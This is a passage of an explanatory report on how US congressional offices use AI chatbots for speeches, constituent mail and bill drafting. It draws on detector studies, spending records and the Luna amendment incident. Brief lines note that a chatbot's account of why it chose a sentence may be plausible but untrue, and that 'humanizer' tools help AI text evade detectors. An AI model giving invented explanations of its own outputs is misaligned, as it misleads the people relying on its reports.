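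The Post notes that staffers have ghostwritten speeches for almost as long as Congress has existed. Staff also write letters for politicians, in Washington and elsewhere. In a PoliticsHome article defending the use of AI, the MP for Northampton South, who receives more than 500 emails a week, pointed out that some British MPs have staff draft every email but send it as if the MP had written it.

The second premise is right about responsibility, since voters can hold a member to a promise whoever drafted it, but it leaves out part of a speechwriter's job. An aide who writes a speech about a bill has to understand the bill, and may notice a weakness in time to warn the member. If the aide only edits a chatbot's draft, the aide may miss the weakness, and nobody in the office will have thought the argument through.

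The third premise is the weakest, because approval means little if nobody reads the text closely. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) warns that AI-generated text may not reflect the intentions of its supposed author, and that using AI to write speeches adds risks of social bias and false statements. It also cites research on courts, where even limited AI support can reduce human oversight to rubber stamping. The unedited replies in Fu and colleagues' experiment suggest that the same could happen with constituents' mail.

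One of the Post's own two objections is that a speechwriter, unlike a chatbot, can be "summoned or fired". This objection is weaker when an aide operates the chatbot, because the member can summon or fire the aide. Slotkin's rule on personal responsibility works this way. The objection is stronger when a legislator works alone. Amber Hulse, a Republican in the South Dakota Senate, uses AI for speeches and constituent email, among other things. Lawmakers there have no full-time staff, so she has no aide to question about a doubtful sentence. She could ask the chatbot why it chose the sentence, but its explanation would be plausible and might not be the real reason.

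The Post also objects that chatbots are made by companies that Congress is supposed to regulate. Human speechwriters can have conflicts of interest too, and some may hope to work for those companies. Congress also buys word processors from Microsoft, but they don't suggest what a member should say about the company. If a company slanted its chatbot's drafts, it could affect hundreds of offices at once, and people would be unlikely to spot the pattern from a single speech. An office could avoid the most obvious conflict fairly easily by writing its speeches on technology policy without a chatbot.

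Critics also worry about authenticity. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* cites research suggesting that citizens value authenticity in politicians more than competence or even integrity. Yet Dolan (2026) reported on a study in which people found AI-generated debate answers more authentic and relevant than politicians' actual answers. Constituents therefore cannot rely on how a speech sounds to tell whether the member means it.

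On balance, the ghostwriting defence holds when an aide who knows the member's views decides what the speech should argue and checks the draft line by line, but not when the chatbot supplies the argument and the aide mainly fixes the style.

### How constituents react to AI-written replies

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch ran some of the first experiments on how using AI to answer constituents affects trust in legislators. In the experiments, described in The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), each participant read four replies to a constituent's message: one written by a person with AI support, one by AI under close human oversight, one by AI alone, and one that was either an ordinary human reply or generic boilerplate. The researchers told some participants which replies AI had helped to draft. All participants then rated how much they agreed that "the legislator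 can be trusted".

Boilerplate replies did badly, and AI-assisted replies did much better, particularly when people had been involved. The GovLab concluded that AI increases constituents' trust, but Kreps and Jakesch cautioned against overstating their own results, and boilerplate is a low standard for comparison.

Fu and colleagues, including Kreps and Jakesch, published numbers from a very similar test. They asked 1,000 people whether replies were "helpful and reasonable" and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Replies that people had edited from a full AI draft scored 0.69, replies by AI alone 0.62 and replies by people without AI 0.57. Generic replies that real legislators had sent in an earlier study scored 0.24. When a label disclosed the use of AI, the edited drafts fell to 0.65 and the replies by AI alone to 0.56.

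Volunteers wrote the human replies, and experienced congressional staff would presumably have written better ones. The study's design is so close to Kreps and Jakesch's that the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Still, the gap between any specific reply and a generic one is very large, and today's models write much better than GPT-3 did.

A small Chinese study had similar results. *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens* (Zhang and Nie, 2025) surveyed 220 citizens and 214 civil servants about messages before and after AI polished the language. Citizens rated the polished government replies clearer, more polite and more trustworthy, and civil servants found polished messages from citizens easier to deal with. These findings may not apply to Congress, because the exchanges were hypothetical and involved government agencies rather than politicians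 whom constituents may have voted against.

Disclosing AI use affects how people judge the sender more than how they judge the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure consistently reduced trust in the people and organisations that used AI. In another study it describes, readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when its author was labelled as using AI, but thought the author less qualified and less hard-working. A constituent could find a letter labelled as written with AI helpful and still think less of the member for sending it.

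In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) found a comparable penalty in politics. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. Either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to them, aiming either to inform or to persuade them. In both countries people judged the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. A letter that an aide has checked is a much milder use of AI, so the penalty for it may well be smaller.

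In a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that policy messages labelled as AI-generated were as persuasive as unlabelled ones (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). This fits with the other results if people mostly hold the use of AI against the sender rather than the argument.

*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested how people respond when they learn that a message was written by AI, which bears on whether an office should tell constituents. In the experiment, 1,500 people read public health messages. Telling them at the start that AI had generated a message made it less credible, and they retained 17 percent less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When readers found out afterwards, they trusted the source substantially less. Nobody suspected AI in the professional-quality messages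 that carried no label. An office that doesn't disclose its use of AI might therefore go undetected for a long time, then lose constituents' trust when an aide accidentally leaves a chatbot's heading in a letter.

People are even warier of talking to a chatbot instead of the member's office. For *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025) surveyed 1,001 American adults and asked roughly half of them about chatbots. Only 21 percent thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way for Congress to hear from people like them, compared with 42 percent for email newsletters and 68 percent for moderated in-person town halls. About 55 percent said they were unlikely to use one. Moses and colleagues did not ask about letters that staff draft with AI and then check.

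In the study by Fu and colleagues, the volunteers who played staffers and received whole drafts were keen to use such a system for their own email, but less comfortable with their legislators using it to reply to them.

### Letters that chatbots write to legislators

Constituents and interest groups can use chatbots too. In 2020 Kreps and her colleague Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 state legislators emails written by people and by GPT-3. They wrote for Brookings that the reply rates differed by only 2 percentage points overall. They worried that language models could distort the legislative agenda by producing unlimited original emails, which are harder to spot than copies of a form letter.

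Evidence from actual mail is mostly anecdotal. McCabe, a state legislator, has described long exchanges in which he gradually realised he was debating a language model, while the constituent did little more than pass messages along. He argued that conscientious representatives are the most vulnerable because they feel obliged to answer. No published count seems to exist of how much of Congress's mail comes from chatbots.

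Neblo warned that AI tools for handling mail could favour "the loudest or most automated voices". A group could have a chatbot write 5,000 letters, each with its own wording and personal story. An office that used AI to sort its mail might count them as coming from 5,000 constituents unless somebody checked the names and addresses.

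## How much AI-written text Congress produces

Outsiders cannot read a member office's mail, but they can run Congress's published speeches and bills through an AI detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (2026), Nicholas Decker used a commercial detector called Pangram to check every bill and the whole Congressional Record, the official record of floor proceedings, from the 118th and 119th Congresses (January 2023 onward). He reports that 25 percent of the documents submitted to the Record in the most recent three months were AI-generated.

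Decker published this as a blog post and called it a first pass at a possible paper. Pangram's maker gave him a large amount of free scanning.

Pangram rated about 3 percent of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26 percent of the Extensions of Remarks, the part of the Record where House members insert written tributes and statements. A chatbot can write a tribute to a retiring fire chief from a name and a few dates, and the stakes are low, whereas a speech on a contested bill needs the member's own position. Some floor speeches also seem to mix human and AI writing, since the apparent use of AI almost doubled when Decker counted partial use. Most tributes were written either entirely by AI or entirely by people.

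It is unclear how the 25 percent figure relates to the other two. It could be their average only if Extensions outnumbered floor speeches by 22 to one. It may cover mainly written submissions, or a later period. Either way, it does not mean that AI wrote a quarter of what members say on the floor.

The House used AI much more than the Senate, partly because House members submit more Extensions and are younger. Decker found that a difference remained after he allowed for both factors. He guesses that the remaining difference comes from the staff.

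### Whether AI changed what members say

Decker had Claude rate the texts on economic policy, social policy, spending, the scope of the federal government and partisanship. The ratings correlated well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure of members' ideology based on their votes. Within both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive, even after he controlled for the member's own ideology. The difference was 30 percent of the gap between the parties.

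Decker thinks the difference reflects the AI companies' house style and which texts offices give to a chatbot, and he does not conclude that chatbots are moving members to the left. A tribute to a food bank may well rate as more progressive than a speech on border security, whoever wrote it. The effect was smaller in bills, where it seemed to come from resolutions, many of which only express an opinion or honour someone, rather than from substantive legislation. The ratings may also be skewed because a language model, Claude, produced them. Decker found that AI speeches are wordier, tend to use "we" rather than "I" and mention fewer specifics, and Claude may rate that style as more progressive. Human raters who did not know which texts Pangram had flagged could check this.

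He found no effect of AI use on the content of substantive bills, and members who used AI did not introduce more of them once he accounted for their earlier productivity. The first result is weaker than it looks because the Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts the text, so a chatbot could suggest a policy without any of its wording appearing in the bill. The second result covers only introduced bills, so it leaves out any growth in drafting requests. A POPVOX Foundation staff member commented under the post that bill counts also miss oversight work, the quality of legislation and help for constituents.

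Decker has withdrawn one of the findings in his post, that aides who change offices carry their AI use with them. His statistical model had not removed the general rise in AI use over time, so an office that had simply followed the trend could appear to have learned from a new aide. After he corrected the error, no evidence for the claim remained, but it still appears in the post's introduction.

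### How a detector works

Pangram is a neural network trained on texts labelled as human or AI-written. Its developers also repeatedly searched for human texts that it wrongly flagged and trained it on those. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) explains that Pangram splits a document into passages, classifies each one and reports what fraction of the document is AI-written. Some other detectors, such as GPTZero, measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to pick likely ones.

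A detector gives each text a score, and the user sets a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts flagged, but it also reduces the detection rate, which is the share of AI texts flagged (Jabarian and Imas, 2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*).

Both rates affect a count like Decker's. The flagged documents consist of the AI texts that the detector caught and the human texts that it flagged by mistake:

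flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the detector catches 95 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, the 25 percent figure corrected for these errors is (25 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 25.5 percent. The 3 percent figure for floor speeches becomes (3 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 2.1 percent. The table shows the results for two other false-positive rates, including the 1 in 10,000 that Pangram advertises.

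| Assumed false-positive rate | True share if 25% flagged | True share if 3% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 26.3% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| 3% | 23.9% | 0% |

The larger figure hardly changes. The result for floor speeches disappears at a false-positive rate of 3 percent, because a detector with that error rate would flag 30 of every 1,000 speeches even if people had written all of them.

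The formula corrects a total but cannot show whether a particular speech is AI-written. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, people would have written about a third of the flagged floor speeches, but only about 3 percent of the flagged documents in the larger group. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint confuses the false-positive rate with the share of flagged texts that people wrote, taking Pangram's advertised rate to mean that a flagged text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. If the advertised rate is right, the chance for a flagged floor speech is still small, but closer to 1 in 300.

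### How accurate Pangram is

Pangram's false-positive rate was well below 3 percent in independent tests. Jabarian and Imas gave it 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews. It flagged none of the longest passages and under 1 percent of the shortest. A free detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent, depending on the genre. The test somewhat favored the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each one's threshold to the same texts they tested it on.

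Later tests also found that Pangram rarely flags human writing. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran the detectors on their default settings, and Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports 2 flags among 20,100 web pages from a control period, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.00 percent for a newer version. In veryfineprint's own test, on 45 old books with no digital edition, Pangram marked four of 8,029 segments as AI-written or AI-assisted. The AI verdicts were correct in a sense, because the AI program that converted the scans to text had invented tables on blank pages.

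Unlike those tests, Allen's (2026) *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* used political speeches. He used Pangram to check 300 extracts from Welsh parliament debates held before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged none of them. With 300 texts and no errors, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whom Pangram partly funded, likewise found almost no AI text in American and Chinese government documents from 2021.

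Decker's floor-speech figure therefore probably reflects a small amount of real AI use. His analysis lacks the kind of control Allen used. Both Congresses he studied began after ChatGPT's release, so he had no congressional text that was certain to be human-written. Tributes and much AI writing are both formulaic, so Pangram might confuse them. Running the Extensions of Remarks from a year such as 2015 through Pangram would show whether it does.

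Missed AI text is a more serious problem. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10 percent when the model was given five samples of an author's work to imitate. Some congressional offices are trying to do this with a member's past statements, so AI use may be hardest to detect in the offices that do it best. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram missed between 13.5 and 19.4 percent of AI-rewritten scientific abstracts, and over 96 percent once a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text, had altered them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to such a tool. Congressional aides have little reason to use a humanizer on routine text such as a tribute to a fire chief. But even without one, if Pangram caught only 80 percent of AI text and never flagged human writing, the true figure behind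 Decker's 25 percent would be about 31 percent.

It is also unclear what counts as "AI-written." In the test on abstracts, Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. It flagged 64 percent of human abstracts from those years that a chatbot had lightly edited, and 80 percent of lightly edited ones from 2023 to 2025. If an aide writes a tribute herself and asks Claude to tidy the grammar, the tribute could be counted in Decker's 26 percent. Counting partly AI-written texts also adds errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false-positive rate on old student essays was much higher when its "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. This is a reason to be wary of the near doubling Decker found when he included partial use.

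### A newer count of floor speeches

The most recent count is *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (Gillham, 2026), which covers every floor remark of more than 100 words from January 2025 to 17 August 2026. Gillham used Originality.ai, the detector his company sells. It classified 8.4 percent of 13,338 remarks in 2025 as likely AI, and 12.2 percent of 8,050 in 2026. The House rate rose from 11.4 to 14.8 percent and the Senate rate from 3.1 to 6.6 percent.

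These rates are several times higher than Decker's 3 percent. Some of the gap may come from the 100-word minimum, which removes brief procedural remarks that are unlikely to be written with a chatbot. (Pangram cannot judge very short texts. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) discarded texts below Pangram's minimum of 70 tokens, which are words or word fragments.) Gillham's period is also later than most of Decker's, and AI use was rising.

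But Originality.ai makes more mistakes. In Epoch AI's test, it flagged 4 percent of the human passages as AI-written, with rates of 10 percent for fiction and about 1 percent for blog posts and scientific writing. Correcting for a false-positive rate of 4 percent and a detection rate of 95 percent lowers Gillham's 12.2 percent to 9 percent and his 8.4 percent to 4.8 percent, and it reduces the Senate's result for 2025 to zero. This correction is rough, because Gillham used different settings and the error rate for speeches may differ from the rate for fiction. The increase from year to year is more reliable than the level, because a constant error rate could not produce it.

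AI use was also uneven across members. Of the 270 members with at least ten remarks in 2026, the detector flagged none of the remarks by 80 members and more than 40 percent of the remarks by 25 others. Gillham found no member who told the chamber that AI had drafted a speech. Sen. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, came closest when he said he had asked his "friendly AI assistant" and presented its answer, but he did not say it had written his remarks.

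Other legislatures have similar rates. In Allen's later sample from Wales, 43 of 300 extracts were flagged, and the share rose from 1 percent in the 2024–25 group to 27 percent in the group from after the 2026 election. In Britain, about 15 percent of the parliamentary statements from 2026 appeared to involve AI, according to the news report *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026). That figure comes from *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, whose researchers trained a detector on parliamentary writing. They held back texts from 2021 and most of 2022 to measure false positives. They chose written statements over transcripts because transcripts contain traces of spontaneous speech. An AI-written floor speech may likewise be harder to detect if the member departs from the script.

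### What the House spends on AI tools

Spending records provide a check that does not depend on detectors. The House has published its expenses online since 2009, and POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* searched them for the names of AI companies and products. House offices spent $70,985 on named AI tools from January to March 2026, 3.5 times as much as in the same months of 2025. From January 2025 to March 2026 they spent $156,693, 72 percent of it on OpenAI. Member offices spent about two-thirds of the total.

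CNBC separately counted $113,740 of spending in the year to March 2026, with 88 percent going to ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Congress hasn't written AI's rules yet*. The two counts differ less than they seem to, because POPVOX included Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, and Descript, which edits audio and video, while CNBC's total consists entirely of ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI accounts for 89 percent of the combined OpenAI and Anthropic spending in POPVOX's figures.

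The House spent less than $8 per employee on AI tools in the first quarter of 2026, based on a staff of roughly 9,200. CNBC found ChatGPT in the spending records of at least 71 member offices, or about one in six. The actual number may be higher, because the records omit free accounts and purchases that aides made themselves and claimed back under a general heading. The House has also been distributing some 6,000 licenses for Copilot, but the records don't show them because Microsoft's entries don't name the product. POPVOX found no spending on Google's Gemini in the House records. It also found no AI tools in the Senate's records, probably because those records are less detailed.

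The timing of payments also complicates the growth figure. An office that pays for a year's subscription in January records all of that spending in one quarter. POPVOX reduced this problem by comparing the same quarter in two years, but an office that switched from monthly to annual payments would still appear to have increased its use.

### What policymakers report

Surveys can reach people whose use of free AI tools doesn't appear in public records. In the survey mentioned earlier, the consultancy Penta Group questioned 2,060 policymakers and senior staff. Of these, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective, up from 17 percent in 2025. Axios, which had exclusive access to the results, reported that this put AI level with experts and web searches as a source. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research (42 percent) and writing and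 editing statements, memos and reports (40 percent).

The respondents came from Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and Axios gave no separate figures for Congress. The results also depend on people's willingness to admit using AI, which may have risen between 2025 and 2026. The finding that 40 percent of respondents write or edit with AI is consistent with Decker's 3 percent for floor speeches, because many of them presumably write memos that the public never sees, and some use AI on only a few of their documents.

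The evidence is mixed on which party uses AI more. In Penta's survey, 69 percent of Republicans used it daily, compared with 57 percent of Democrats. Gillham's detector flagged 19.3 percent of House Republicans' remarks in 2026 and 10.8 percent of House Democrats'. Yet CNBC found that Democratic offices spent $54,165 on identifiable AI tools, while Republican offices spent $15,782. Republican aides may rely more on free accounts or on Copilot, which the spending records don't show. Democratic aides may use their subscriptions mostly for research, which a detector would not pick up. Usage logs from the House's approved tools could help settle the question, but they would not cover the personal accounts that some aides still use.

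## AI-drafted bills and amendments in the House

In June 2026 an aide to Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, accidentally left more direct evidence of AI use in a public record than detectors, spending records or surveys provide. Luna had filed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy, and her office had sent the House Rules Committee a short summary of it. The summary on the committee's website included the time 11:25 AM, four question marks and the words "Claude responded:". John Hudson, a Washington Post reporter, shared a screenshot on 24 June, according to The Advocate (2026), and the stray words soon disappeared from the site.

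Luna's explanation soon changed too. She first wrote that her staff had "used AI to correct a draft text and didn't edit", as quoted in Engadget's *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling*. She deleted that post and wrote that they had used AI only on the summary, to check spelling and grammar, not on the amendment. In another post she called the text an "AI summary", and she later told The Washington Post that there was nothing illegal about her staffer "doing a summary".

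The stray text suggests that Claude wrote the summary rather than just checking its spelling. When someone copies a whole exchange with a chatbot, the words before the marker are normally the user's own. Here they included "example specific factors" and "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)", which look like the end of instructions that gave a sample of the desired format. Other members' summaries use the "identical to" wording. One entry in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the defense bill, describes its amendment as identical to a bill from the current Congress.

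The amendment itself is a separate document, which Luna filed as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to designate the military's support activities at the southwest land border as a named operation, partly to give them a unified budget and reporting. Nothing public shows that Claude wrote any of this. The file name contains digits that appear to record 11:26 a.m. on 23 June, a minute after the time in the summary. If both times are from the same morning, the aide probably already had the finished amendment and was using Claude to fill in the submission form. That would fit Luna's account, although somebody could have used a chatbot on the text earlier. The screenshot is far from enough evidence for The New Republic's headline, *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*.

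Luna's office broke no law or House rule, as the Post concluded. House guidance bars staff from using AI to finalise legislation, but a summary is not legislation and has no legal force. The guidance would also have allowed staff to draft the amendment itself with Claude, as long as a person finished the text.

A bad summary can still do harm, because members had filed hundreds of amendments to the defense bill and a busy colleague may read only a sentence or two about each. The time stamp was embarrassing but harmless, while a fluent summary that left out half of what an amendment did would have attracted no attention. FedScoop reported from a hearing in June that fewer than 3 percent of AI-written bill summaries met the standards of the Congressional Research Service, which writes the official summaries.

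Luna also claimed more broadly that "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI". She wrote that all House bill text comes from the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which "is prohibited from using AI". Two months later, officials who knew the office's work gave a very different account.

### How an idea becomes bill text

An aide usually brings the office an idea, such as a tax break for people who look after elderly parents. An attorney who specialises in that area of law asks who should qualify, what it should cost and which agency should run it. The attorney then writes the text, fits it into existing law and revises it with the aide. Warren Burke, the head of the office, regards these sessions as training for the aides, who have to explain the bill to their member.

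Members can also bring their own text. Burke (2025) told House appropriators in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that the office recently created a "formatting only" track for clients who want no legal review, which lets its attorneys spend their time on clients who do. So Luna was wrong that all bill text comes from the office. A draft by a chatbot or a lobbyist could become a properly formatted bill without any House attorney considering what it does.

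The House Office of the Legislative Counsel used to have more control over the order of work. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, worked. Members first agreed on a policy in outline. Hussey then questioned committee staff about its consequences and alternatives before he and his colleague John Buckley wrote the statutory language. In the mid-1990s, the tax-writing committee began requiring actual text before it took up a proposal. Outside groups also began supplying more drafts. Chatbots take this change further because they can produce ten pages of text before anyone has made the choices it implies.

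The attorneys have little time to make up for that. In the 118th Congress (2023 to the start of 2025), they prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. With 68 attorneys on staff in 2024, that comes to about 380 documents per attorney a year, or three every two working days. Members introduced only 10,564 bills, so most of this work never became public.

### What officials told Politico

On 17 August 2026 Politico reported that errors in AI-written drafts were straining the office. Its reporter, Owen Dahlkamp, interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. They said congressional aides and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills that the attorneys then had to repair. Four staffers involved in drafting said AI use was becoming routine in the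 House, and one called it "absolutely terrifying".

The most widely repeated claim was that the attorneys spend longer fixing an AI draft than they would spend writing the bill from scratch. It came from one anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology. Several outlets, including The Next Web in its introduction, stated it as fact, but nobody has published a count of hours to support it.

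The claim is plausible, at least for some bills. An attorney who starts with an idea can ask the aide what the member wants, but one who starts with a long AI draft has to work out which details the member wants and which the chatbot just filled in, and must check every reference to existing law. The aide may not be much help. Staff who draft with AI do not have to "learn the issue as deeply", according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which describes a Politico report.

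Burke declined to comment to Politico, but he had made a milder version of the same point in March, in written testimony to Congress, that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer produced it. A lobbyist's draft can cause the same trouble. AI mainly makes such drafts much cheaper to produce, including for people who could never have paid a lawyer to write one.

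### Three errors and what they would do

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI will miss the differences between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. To a voter these may all sound like ways of giving people money, but in law they have very different effects:

| Form of a $1,000 benefit | What it does | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Takes $1,000 off the tax a person owes | Anyone who owes at least $1,000, and people who owe less if the credit is refundable |
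| Deduction | Takes $1,000 off taxable income | Someone in the 12 percent bracket saves $120, someone in the 37 percent bracket $370 |
| Exclusion | Leaves a certain $1,000 payment out of taxable income | Only people who receive that kind of payment |
| Grant | Pays out $1,000 | Anyone eligible, including people who owe no tax, if Congress provides the money |

A member might promise $1,000 to family caregivers, and a chatbot might draft the benefit as a $1,000 tax deduction. If the bill passed, a caregiver in the 12 percent bracket would save $120, and one with no taxable income would get nothing. The tax authorities would have to apply the statute as written, and a court would not turn the deduction into a credit to match the member's press release, so Congress would have to pass another law. Drafting the benefit as a tax provision rather than a grant also affects which committee considers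 the bill, since tax provisions go to Ways and Means and grant programs usually go elsewhere.

Definitions also cause trouble. A person who works with the office told Politico that a bill defining "state" as only the 50 states, for example, can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal program. If such a bill paid states to replace lead water pipes, the agency in charge could not send Washington a share, even if the sponsor had clearly meant to include it, because an agency may spend money only as Congress has directed. A lawsuit by the city would probably fail too, since courts generally follow the definitions Congress writes into law.

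This mistake is easy to miss because most people use "state" to mean the 50 states. A drafter can't avoid it by always using the widest definition. If the same bill required every "state" to pay a quarter of the cost, adding tribal nations to the definition would require them to pay too. An attorney would ask the aide whether the member wanted that. A chatbot can ask too, but when an aide tells it to write a bill, it will usually write one without asking.

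Politico's sources also complained of wrong citations. Most bills change existing laws through exact instructions, such as striking certain words from a numbered section and inserting others. Language models tend to hallucinate arbitrary facts like section numbers, and Medicare law has many of them. The three-day hospital rule for nursing-facility stays is in section 1861(i) of the Social Security Act, and the 100-day limit is in section 1812. The US Code, which arranges federal laws by subject, numbers the three-day rule differently, as section 1395x(i) of title 42. Congress has never enacted title 42 as a law in its own right, so a bill to change the rule should amend the Act.

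If a chatbot directed the change to section 1812, the instruction might refer to words that are not in that section and so have no effect. If the words did appear there, the bill would change a different rule. Courts sometimes correct an obvious slip, but only when they are sure what Congress meant, and in the meantime patients and hospitals would not know which rule applied. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called incorrect references "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". According to NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals*, officials also feared that the revisions would delay bills.

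All of this is still a warning about what could happen. Politico found no bill put to a vote in either chamber that had turned out to be entirely AI-written, though some may have been partly AI-written. People also made these mistakes long before chatbots, as TaxProf Blog points out about Ballou's tax example. If the attorneys are spending extra time catching the errors, that would help explain why Decker found no effect of AI use on the content of substantive bills.

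### Has AI increased the office's workload?

Politico's article also cited a 72 percent rise in requests to the office, and Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* put the figure directly under its headline. The figure matches the counts Burke reported in April 2025, which were 5,623 requests for legislation in the first 60 days of the 119th Congress and 3,271 in the same period of the 118th.

A year later, Burke gave a much smaller figure. The Next Web reports that he testified at the House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) on 17 March that the office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the 119th Congress. That was 5.7 percent more than the 21,979 in the comparable period of the 118th.

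Subtracting the early figures from the later ones shows what happened in between:

| Period | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Following 11 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If Burke counted requests the same way both times, the whole increase came in the first 60 days, and after that the office received fewer requests than in the same period two years before. AI use in Congress grew during those later months, so a large number of AI-written bills should have raised the count. Members may just have sent in their ideas earlier. The 118th Congress also started slowly because the House took four days to elect a Speaker. In his 2025 testimony, Burke mentioned AI only as something his office was trying to understand, not as a reason for the increase.

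The number of bills was also rising long before anyone in Congress had a chatbot. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress and 9,709 in the 117th, an increase of 49 percent. The 117th ended about a month after the release of ChatGPT, and the number of bills grew by 9 percent from the 117th to the 118th.

AI could still be adding to the attorneys' workload, because a count of requests does not measure how long each one takes. If a tenth of all requests now arrived as AI drafts, and each took 50 percent longer than an ordinary request, the attorneys' work would grow by 5 percent even with no change in the number of requests. That is nearly as much as the rise over the whole 13 months. Something like this could well be happening if the adviser is right that repair takes longer than drafting from scratch. In March Burke wrote, "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand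 our workload", which suggests that he expected most of the effect to come later.

The office faces other pressures. It had 73 attorneys in April 2025, up from 47 in 2018, but their average experience had fallen from 15.5 years to 12.1. The attorneys who know an area of law best also have to train the newcomers, which Burke called a "training bottleneck". By the time of his 2026 testimony, the office had 78 attorneys, 58 percent of them with less than ten years' service. BPC Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, asked appropriators to increase the office's funding, partly because the *Loper Bright* decision means Congress has to write laws more explicitly.

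The office could find out how much work AI adds by recording which requests arrive with drafted text and how many hours each one takes. Recording which drafts came from a chatbot would be harder. One staffer told Politico that people who draft with AI tend not to mention it, because it still feels taboo.

### The office's own software

Luna's statement that the office may not use AI was roughly right about commercial chatbots, but its attorneys have used another kind of AI for years. The Comparative Print Suite finds the laws a bill would amend and shows their amended text with the changes marked. It uses natural language processing to interpret instructions such as "strike" and "insert". The tool predates AI-drafted bills, although Engadget described it as part of the office's response to them. Roll Call (2019) reported that the Clerk of the House was building such a tool for members and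 staff, and that the office's attorneys could already use it but had to check its accuracy.

The main difference between the Comparative Print Suite and a chatbot is that the suite returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, where a chatbot would usually write something plausible. "There's no hallucinations," Hershowitz told Politico.

The comparison tool is a good check for broken citations. If a bill strikes words from a section that does not contain them, the software should report a problem. It would not flag a valid instruction that amends the wrong section, although an aide who expected a change to the three-day rule would probably notice that the 100-day limit had changed instead. It also cannot detect that a draft creates a deduction when the aide wanted a credit. Running every AI draft through the tool before sending it to the attorneys could still save them a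 good deal of tedious work. The American Governance Institute (AGI, 2026) has asked appropriators to make the tool public, which would let outside groups check their drafts as well.

Burke testified that a group of his staff was also evaluating Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, with the House's authorisation, for work such as legal research. Charlotte Lee of the software company Granicus, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, complained to Politico that members and interest groups may write with AI while the attorneys cannot use commercially available tools. She called this "a complete incongruency". The Copilot trial answers only part of her complaint, because it is limited to one group of staff. Caution about the attorneys' use of AI seems reasonable, since they usually check drafts from members' offices for mistakes but nobody in the House routinely checks theirs.

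### Which drafting suits a chatbot

Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute, told Politico that AI is useful for many things but is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". Ballou similarly thinks AI can help lawmakers process information but cannot replace the art of drafting.

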